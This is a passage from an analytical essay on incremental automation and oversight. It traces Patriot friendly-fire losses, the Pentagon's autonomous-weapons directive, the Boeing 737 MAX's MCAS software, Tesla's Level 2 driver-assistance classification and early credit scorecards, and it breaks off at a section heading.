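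The Patriot friendly-fire losses of 2003 are closer to a failure of delegation. Patriot is an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, in the first days of the Iraq War, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for that classification were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew's training had done little to prepare them for false alarms.

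A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered launchers to be made ready in case of attack. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

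In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties while Iraq had made only nine ballistic missile attacks. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by that much, false alarms can make up a large share of the warnings from even a very accurate classifier. If Patriot had misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile and recognised every real one, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery. But an operator who had learned from tests that the computer was nearly always right could easily trust a given warning too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

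The board found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and improving identification and communication between units. No other inquiry into these accidents came as close to questioning delegation. But the board wanted more human control because the machine made mistakes, an argument that would no longer apply if engineers corrected them. Bode and Watts found that experts' concerns about such systems had changed some tactics but had not led to a wider reconsideration of whether militaries should keep adding automation to air defence.

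### The American exemption

In November 2012, days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Scharre, then a Pentagon official, had led the group that drafted it. The directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also created a *senior review*, in which two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces could field them. This was the closest American policy came to a procedure for deciding whether to hand over a decision to fire to a machine.

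The systems that had already taken over that decision did not have to go through the new review. The directive exempted human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided that they do not select people as targets. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all fit this description. The exemption depends on how the military uses a weapon, not on its age, so a new gun designed for the same purpose would also be exempt. It is a legacy exemption in the sense that its limits were based on an established use.

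Exempt weapons still had to pass other checks. The Pentagon considered them under its normal procurement rules, and the directive required tests of every autonomous weapon and of any later changes to it. After an upgrade, engineers had to check that critical safety features had not got worse and look for new behaviors. This is a serious technical review of incremental change, but an upgrade that gives the gun more of the crew's decisions can still pass if the gun makes them safely.

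The exemption could be defended on the grounds that militaries had decades of experience with these weapons and that ships needed them. A senior official who had to approve every version of Phalanx would probably have learned little. But experience with a gun on a ship's deck is less helpful for judging weapons in other settings, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original directive, extended the exemption to more of those settings. The table compares the treatment of autonomous weapons that can use lethal force under an operator's supervision.

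| Use of the weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a base with people in it | Exempt | Exempt, even if the weapon is somewhere else and connected by a network |
| Defending a ship or vehicle with people on board | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt on board or over a network |
| Defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Senior review | Exempt if the target is equipment |
| Attacking without any of these defensive purposes | Senior review | Senior review |

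The change for uncrewed vehicles is larger than it looks, because the original justification was that people would die if firing had to wait for permission, and a drone has no crew aboard to protect. The 2023 clause also lacks the condition that the attack be too fast or too large for people to handle. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that the word "defending" was doing "a ton of work". A robotic dog carrying supplies could have a cannon for its own protection, and if it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. The clause allows only equipment to be targeted, but, as the site noted, enemy tanks usually have people inside.

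Breaking Defense was also concerned about the networked weapons. If the connection fails, a distant supervisor may no longer see what the weapon is doing, and the site read the new rule as allowing the weapon to keep firing. Continued fire might save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it might also kill people in an accident like those of 2003. The exemption still applies only to "operator-supervised" weapons, so someone could argue that a weapon whose supervisor has lost contact no longer qualifies. Michael Horowitz, who had written about autonomous weapons with Scharre and was by then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described the revisions as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements".

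The 2023 directive was stricter about gradual change in one respect. It required a senior review when engineers turned an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, and a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings took it outside what officials had approved. The upgraded weapon was compared with the version officials had approved, so it could not escape review simply because each upgrade was small. This safeguard did not apply to exempt weapons, because they had no senior approval to be compared with.

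It is hard to tell how often the review has taken place. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. So in the policy's first seven years, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the deputy secretary of defense had waived it, as he may in cases of urgent military need. The first explanation is plausible, because the most advanced autonomous weapons were still experiments and the directive does not cover early research. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, officials would not discuss particular weapons. Their silence had become routine by that October, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

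Congress has tried to learn more about the waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the enacted section's title as "Notification of waivers" under the directive. But only weapons that need a review need a waiver, so a notice about waivers would not cover exempt weapons. The 2023 directive requires officials to document internally why the exemption applies to those weapons.

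Public confusion about the policy may also have protected it from argument. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, though no such rule exists. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out another source of confusion, which is that many existing weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their mode. One of its examples is C-RAM, which uses a land version of Phalanx to defend bases against rockets and mortar shells. An operator can move C-RAM from one category to another by turning a switch.

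A presidential order did set off a wider argument in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum aimed to speed up the adoption of AI, including by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the first fixed cycle for revising the directive, although the 2012 version already had an expiry date. A yearly review could reveal how far a series of small changes had gone, if officials compared each version with the first, but it could also let them widen the exemptions a little each time.

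Within days, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that stressed human judgment and responsibility while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published questions he had sent the Pentagon about friendly fire, civilians in host countries and consultation with allies. He also warned against limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgment, a concern closer to delegation itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document now at the centre of a fierce discussion. By then it had governed such weapons for more than 13 years, and no upgrade to a gun had brought it wide attention.

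### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have had the same difficulty with weapons already in service. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon describe a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of war, notes that this description covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. A treaty banning everything that fits it would take weapons away from many of the states that have to agree to the treaty. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate about 2,000 close-in weapons.

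Campaigners were also willing to accept these weapons. *Losing Humanity* had drawn attention to Phalanx and Iron Dome in 2012 because people had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. But in a 2020 document about the treaty it wanted, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that both systems "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them.

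These are sensible reasons. If even the campaign found Phalanx acceptable when it considered the gun directly, people may have argued little about it because there was less to object to.

Each of the campaign's reasons can weaken, though. Bode and Watts note that Phalanx, Goalkeeper and the Russian AK-630M can also fire at small boats, which usually have people in them. Russia's state arms exporter advertises an upgraded AK-630M for use against exposed troops on shore. An override becomes less useful as response times shorten. The description can stop being true without anyone building a new kind of weapon, so an exemption based on what Phalanx did in 1980 might later cover something campaigners would never have accepted.

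For this reason, two clauses in the draft text that government experts have discussed in Geneva matter more than their modest wording suggests. One covers possible exclusions from the rules, and the other the review of modifications. If states permanently excluded a class of weapons, they could improve a weapon in that class for decades without bringing it under the new rules. If the exclusion held only while a weapon met stated conditions, such as firing only at munitions, states could review each modification to check whether the weapon still met them. The order of the clauses would matter too, because a duty to review modified autonomous weapons is of little use if the definition already excludes the modified weapon.

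The legal reviews that states should already carry out on modified weapons are a poor substitute for such a clause, because most states do not publish the results. Outsiders therefore have little chance to notice that an old gun is now used against new kinds of targets.

The experts adopted a text in September 2026, and in November states agreed to continue the talks until 2028. By then Phalanx will have been in service for 48 years, and militaries will be able to argue that any autonomous weapons they introduce in the meantime are already established.

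## Autopilot in aircraft and cars: new functions approved under old categories

Airliners have no exemption like the one that covers Phalanx. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a manufacturer's changes to an aircraft's design, and since 2000 it has had a rule intended for designs that change a little at a time. One would therefore expect aviation regulators, more than any others, to notice incremental automation.

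### From a gyroscope to the A320

On 18 June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with both hands in the air, while his mechanic climbed out on a wing. Gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their orientation, detected any tilt, and the apparatus moved the control surfaces to level the aircraft. This automated the constant small corrections that keep an aeroplane upright, but Sperry still decided where to go, how high and how fast.

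By the 1930s autopilots could hold a course for hours, which allowed Wiley Post to fly around the world alone in 1933. In September 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic from Newfoundland to England under automatic control, including take-off and landing. The crew set the programme in advance and watched it run.

Airlines automated landing later. In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident carrying passengers from Paris touched down automatically at Heathrow. British engineers had worked on automatic landing because equipment that follows a radio beam can find a runway that a pilot cannot see in fog. The system controlled when to raise the nose before touchdown, which was previously judged by pilots, and the crew still decided whether to continue or climb away.

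In 1982 the Boeing 767 entered service with a flight management computer. Pilots had previously worked out each heading, height and speed and set the autopilot to match. The computer stored the whole route, calculated the most economical speed and the point at which to start descending, and sent instructions to the autopilot and the engines. Much of the pilots' work was now to enter a plan and check that the aircraft followed it. The 767 also flew without a flight engineer, a change that unions had disputed.

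The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, let computers overrule the pilot. Its pilots move a small sidestick, and computers translate the movement into commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation the computers will not let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or slow into a stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Pilots could switch off or overpower most earlier devices. When enforcing these limits, the A320's computers act at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even though the pilot decides nearly everything else about the flight. Airbus had a good reason for the limits, because stalls and other losses of control kill people. Boeing instead let pilots of its 777 exceed similar limits by using more force.

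These changes were public, and Airbus advertised the A320's controls as a breakthrough. Regulators examined each system as equipment on a passenger aircraft, asking how often it would fail and what would happen if it did. The technical review was demanding, but it had no separate stage for considering how much of the flying should be left to people.

### The changed product rule

Before selling an aircraft, a manufacturer needs a *type certificate*, the FAA's approval of the design. Safety standards become stricter over time, so anyone who changes an old design has to know which year's standards apply. An earlier wording of the rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let the manufacturer choose between the standards in the original certificate and the current ones.

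That choice encouraged manufacturers to keep modifying old aircraft. When the FAA replaced the rule in 2000, it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making multiple changes to already approved designs more often. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title said the agency had needed the new rule because "incremental design approval changes accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

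The rule is section 21.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the version in force in August 2026, which the government's online code publishes as *Designation of applicable regulations*, the changed parts of an aircraft, and any areas they affect, must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. There are three exceptions. A manufacturer may use older standards:

- for a change that the FAA finds is not significant;
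- for an area that the change does not affect;
- for an affected area where meeting the current standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. The FAA must also judge each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes", so a manufacturer shouldn't be able to avoid current standards by dividing a large change into small ones.

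Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, an aircraft needs a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. Otherwise, the investigation covers the change and its effects, and the rest of the aircraft keeps its earlier approval.

### How MCAS grew

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX was its twelfth derivative. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traced the MAX to competition from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus offered the A320 with more efficient engines, and the next year American Airlines told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which an industry analyst estimated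 would cost about $10 billion. It chose instead to put new engines on the existing 737, which would cost about $3 billion.

The changed product rule worked as intended at first. In 2012 Boeing gave the FAA a list of 201 significant differences between the MAX and its predecessor, and the agency found that the MAX was a significant change to the whole aircraft. Current standards therefore applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. One standard covered how the cockpit alerts pilots to faults. Newly certified airliners commonly had a system that displays faults and helps the crew deal with the most urgent first, but the 737 had never had one. Boeing argued that adding it would cost too much for the safety it would bring, and the FAA agreed.

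The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose was already high relative to the oncoming air, engine thrust tended to push it higher, which could lead to a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled, although the standards required it to change smoothly. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then decided on software.

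The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA (2020) explained in its review of the MAX that MCAS belonged to the speed trim system, which adjusts the stabiliser while a pilot is flying by hand. Its purpose, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), was to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Unlike an autopilot, which takes over a task the pilot has chosen to hand over, MCAS changed how the aircraft behaved while the pilot believed he was flying it himself.

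MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights hardly ever encounter, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, including those flown after every take-off, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS also depended on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was high, the pilot could counter MCAS with a switch, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released it. Each push moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, regardless of its starting position, so repeated pushes could move it too far for the pilot to correct by pulling on the column.

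Boeing had earlier built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had less power over the stabiliser, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. An engineer who knew MCAS from the tanker could easily have underestimated the danger of the MAX system because it had the same name.

### Why the review was limited

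In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, stressing that it was "a new function" might have "greater certification and training impact". They proposed calling it an addition to speed trim outside the company and MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and a function that looked new threatened that goal.

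Some Boeing employees seem to have anticipated Rayner's novelty trap, and they planned to present MCAS as familiar from the start. Their description was technically correct, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests. The evidence therefore shows that some employees wanted regulators to think of MCAS as an extension of an existing system, and why they wanted this, but it doesn't show that Boeing hid the software.

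The FAA also relied on Boeing for much of the certification work. Congress has encouraged the agency to let manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congressional Research Service). Aviation officials also call this "delegation," though the decision passes to another person rather than to a machine. By November 2016 Boeing's representatives were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. The agency and Boeing wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the aircraft, and none was specifically about MCAS.

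Boeing told pilots even less about MCAS. Its managers approved the stronger version of the system at a meeting on the morning of 30 March 2016. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it. Boeing knew, but never told the FAA, that in a 2012 simulator test one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had judged the result "catastrophic".

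On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it. The FAA told airlines to use a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after false sensor readings, and all 157 people on board died. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX. It allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilot enough control to overcome it.

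### A rule that everyone had followed

After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative. The process had dealt well with separate changes, but it had not adequately covered their cumulative effects, the way systems worked together or the demands on the crew.

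The rule covers changes and the areas they affect. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, and MCAS did not affect it, so the sensor fell outside the review. But the sensor affected MCAS, so a false reading that had once been a nuisance could now move the tail. Panel members recommended that regulators also look at areas "affecting a change". The recommendation matters for software generally, because a new program can make an old, thoroughly tested component far more important without altering it.

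The panel also found a gap in the guidance on when a change requires a new certificate. The guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or the crew's role as "substantial". A manufacturer might need a new certificate for stretching the fuselage far enough but not for transferring much of the pilot's work to a computer. Under its rule against gradual change, the FAA considered mainly changes to the aircraft and gave very little weight to changes in how the aircraft and its crew divided the work.

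The House committee went further. Its report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department had reached a milder conclusion. Every expert it asked said that a new type certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", since a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts.

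The engineer has the stronger argument about alerts, because a new certificate would have removed the exceptions for old equipment. But the experts may have been right about MCAS. If Boeing had described the software in the same way and the same few specialists had read the documents, the FAA would not have learned from a new certificate alone that the software had become four times as powerful.

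Congress changed aircraft certification law in December 2020. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020), the FAA must now check the assumptions about how people will respond to critical features, including novel ones, before it lets a manufacturer approve them. From 2022, the FAA also had to approve each new employee a manufacturer chose to act on the agency's behalf. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists a requirement for comprehensive safety analysis of design changes, and *Division V*, from Senator Cantwell's office, describes a confidential system for manufacturers' employees to report concerns.

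These provisions would make another MCAS harder to miss. But according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*, the law did not change the basic framework for certification. The international panel's members had wanted manufacturers to assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, but in August 2026 section 21.101 still referred to the change and the areas it affects, with the same three exceptions.

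Almost all the criticism after the 737 MAX crashes was about safety, training and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Most of it would not have applied to an MCAS with reliable sensors and limited power. Critics treated whether software should move the tail without the pilot's command or knowledge mainly as a question about what to put in the manual.

### Twenty changes below the threshold

The general weakness of reviewing changes one at a time is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that people make all the decisions in some system, and that a regulator reviews any change that moves at least 10% of the remaining human decisions to a machine. The operator makes 20 changes, each of which moves 7%. If each change moves a fraction *d*, the share left to people after *n* changes is

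(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23

People now make about 23% of the decisions, and the regulator has reviewed none of the changes. People's share fell below half at the tenth change. Later changes also look smaller compared with the original system, because the twentieth automates less than 2% of the decisions that people made at the start.

Suppose the regulator instead added up all the changes since its last review. Two changes would together move 1 − 0.93² = 13.5% of the decisions, so every second change would trigger a review, for ten reviews in all. The regulator might approve all ten and arrive at the same 23%, but someone would have had ten chances to object.

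The figures are invented, and no aviation rule counts decisions this way. The example doesn't describe Section 21.101, which requires the FAA to consider earlier changes. It doesn't describe the MAX either, since the FAA found the aircraft as a whole significantly changed, so its changes didn't slip under a threshold. But the FAA adds up changes to the design, not decisions handed to software, and a design can change very little while software takes over more of the crew's decisions. A simple count of decisions would treat choosing the cabin temperature and pushing the nose down as equal, so a regulator would have to weight them by importance, and people would argue about the weights.

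### Who is driving a Level 2 car

American carmakers have no equivalent of the type certificate. They certify for themselves that a car meets federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) generally steps in after a defect appears. Regulators therefore have fewer chances to examine new driving software before customers use it, and much depends on how the manufacturer classifies it.

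The usual classification comes from SAE International, an engineering association, which first published its levels of driving automation in 2014.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
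| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system signals |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

A car can make exactly the same movements at Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible for noticing hazards, so in principle she is driving even if she has not touched the wheel for an hour. Under SAE's standard, the level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system for, not on tests of the car. A company can keep improving a Level 2 system until it handles nearly every journey, and the system stays at Level 2 as long as the company requires the driver to supervise. Successive updates can therefore leave the SAE level unchanged, even though they would appear to move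 the system up Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. It kept a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, mainly on motorways. In October 2020 the company began giving selected customers a test version of Full Self-Driving, which also made turns and responded to traffic lights on city streets. Tesla delivered both through software updates and classified both as Level 2.

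California had regulated the testing of autonomous vehicles since 2014. Companies needed a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent security. They also had to report collisions and any time the driver took over from the software. But state law covered only technology that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-streets software needed constant supervision and would still be Level 2 when the company released it widely. The department accepted this, so customers could try unfinished software on public roads without the training or reporting that the state required for professional test drivers.

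Tesla had a testing permit but reported only 562 miles of autonomous testing in California between 2016 and 2024. By spring 2024, according to the company, its customers had driven more than a billion miles with Full Self-Driving. In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering the classification, after videos showed the software making dangerous mistakes. It then took action against Tesla's advertising of the software, but the software stayed outside the testing rules.

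The department's reading of the law is defensible. Full Self-Driving did need supervision, and treating it as autonomous might have encouraged drivers to stop watching. But a rule that exempts a system because a person must monitor it depends on that person doing it. Where drivers mostly trust the car, their control under Level 2 is only nominal, but they are still legally responsible.

### Crash reports, a recall and a verdict

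Federal regulators got around the categories by tracking crashes. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 or higher automated system had been active within the previous 30 seconds. Companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems in about the first ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. These numbers can't be used to rank manufacturers, because NHTSA did not know how far each company's cars had driven with the systems on, and Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically while many others do not. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which the most serious result was that a car needed towing.

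NHTSA also investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible. In more than half of those, it was at least five seconds, which would usually have given an attentive driver time to brake.

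In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update, installed without a service visit, that added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had been in further crashes and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. The agency had treated weak human supervision as a defect in the car, which is a more searching view than the SAE levels suggest. But the update was meant to make drivers supervise better, and Autopilot kept all its functions.

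In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him two-thirds of the fault and Tesla one-third. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

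The verdict weakens the assumption that a manufacturer can make the driver wholly responsible by calling a system Level 2. It may also encourage companies to market such systems more cautiously, since the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's claims led drivers to trust Autopilot too much. But the verdict does not change the SAE levels or bind other courts, and Tesla could still appeal after the trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn it.

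California's dispute with Tesla over advertising ended after the company changed its wording. An administrative judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading, and in December 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The company had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving. The software remained Level 2, and its users still needed no testing permit.

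In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering nearly 2.9 million Teslas. It followed 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with Full Self-Driving on, some by running red lights. Tesla had begun carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, that June with nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee sat in the front passenger seat. The cars used a version of the software that customers had been supervising. The company could thus develop a system for years as driver assistance and decide for itself when to present it as a replacement for the driver.

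### The case for old categories

Using an established category can improve safety. A modified aircraft keeps parts that have worked for millions of flights, and pilots who move between similar cockpits are less likely to reach for the wrong switch. If every improvement required a new certificate, manufacturers would probably make fewer of them, and airlines would fly older aircraft for longer. The system that approved the MAX also had an excellent record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

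The benefit is even clearer in cars. Automatic emergency braking takes the decision to brake from the driver in the last second or two before a crash, and carmakers could introduce it without waiting for a regulator to approve a new kind of vehicle. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by 2022, three years sooner than NHTSA expected it could require it by regulation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, has found that such systems cut rear-end crashes by about half, so delaying them for a long public argument about whether a machine should be allowed to brake would have led to more deaths.

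This argument is stronger for functions that step in briefly when a person has failed than for those that take over ordinary driving and leave the person to watch. In 2024 the same institute reported little evidence that partial automation, which combines steering and speed control, prevents crashes. Its president compared such systems to conveniences like power windows and heated seats. Emergency braking and Full Self-Driving have both spread as driver assistance, but only emergency braking has a safety record that would justify so little scrutiny.

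## Credit scoring: a person signs while the score decides

A driver supervising a Level 2 car can see the road, but a loan officer usually knows the applicant only through a file and a credit score. The score often determines the decision before she signs.

Lenders score applicants with a *scorecard*, a table that turns facts about an applicant into points. A clerk or a program adds up the points, and the lender normally approves anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. The scorecard below uses invented figures.

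| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| Does the applicant own her home? | Owns 25, rents 12 |
| How long has she had her job? | Under 2 years 10, 2 to 8 years 18, longer 28 |
| How often has she paid late in the past two years? | Never 35, once 18, more often 0 |
| Which bank accounts does she have? | Current and savings 20, current only 12, none 0 |

An applicant who rents, has had her job for five years, has paid late once and has both accounts scores 12 + 18 + 18 + 20 = 68. The bank's cut-off is 70, so it refuses her. It would have lent to her if she had owned her home, which would have given her 81, or if its managers had set the cut-off at 65.

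Statisticians work out the points by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who didn't. In many modern scorecards the total rises with the logarithm of the odds of repayment, for instance:

*S* = 70 + 20 log₂(*odds* / 10)

On this scorecard, a total of 70 means ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 20 points doubles those odds. If the bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default, it breaks even at ten to one, so a manager who cared only about profit would set the cut-off at 70. The applicant with 68 points has a 9.7% chance of defaulting, compared with 9.1% for someone at the cut-off. An officer might reasonably think something in the file outweighs such a small difference, and many lenders let her overrule the score.

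### A thousand applications

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 700 reach the cut-off. The officer looks at every file and overrides the card 30 times.

| Applicant's total | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut-off (700 people) | 690 | 10 |
| Below the cut-off (300 people) | 20 | 280 |

Her override rate is 3%, so of the 1,000 applicants whose decisions she has signed, 970 received the result the scorecard alone would have given them.

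This looks like nominal human control, but the override rate alone can't prove it. The officer may simply agree with the card, since a person who keeps missing payments is obviously a poor risk. To find out, the bank could ask her to decide a sample of files without the score. If the sample suggested that she would have disagreed with the card about 150 of the 1,000 applicants, she must have deferred to it in about 120 cases. If she would have disagreed about only 35, she hardly ever deferred, and the low rate reflects her own judgement.

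### From the interview to the card

American lenders kept files on people long before credit scores existed. In *Creditworthy* (2017), the historian Josh Lauer traces the practice to nineteenth-century agencies that collected reports on people's character as well as their debts. Credit managers in shops later prided themselves on judging a customer in an interview. In Lauer's account, scoring gradually replaced this moral idea of creditworthiness with a statistical one.

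In 1956 two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac, founded a company in California. They wrote to fifty large lenders offering a scoring system, and only one, American Investment of St. Louis, replied. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) recounts that Fair, Isaac installed the first commercial scorecards there in 1958 and had a system for the lender's 800 offices by 1960. The clerks had no calculators, so Fair, Isaac designed a card that required only addition.

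Building a scorecard took much human judgement. Analysts photographed handwritten ledgers, and women working at home turned the entries into codes. Someone had to decide whether a borrower counted as "bad" after one missed payment or only after three months of paying nothing. The lender's managers then chose the cut-off. People therefore still shaped every decision, but they did so once, in advance and for all applicants, so the clerk who met an applicant had less to decide.

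The early cards also repeated lenders' earlier choices, because the records covered people the lender had already accepted. Poon describes the result as a modest improvement on the existing business, since a lender could make as many loans with fewer defaults, or more loans at the same default rate. A company could buy such a card without believing it was replacing its staff's judgement with a machine.

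### A remedy for biased loan officers

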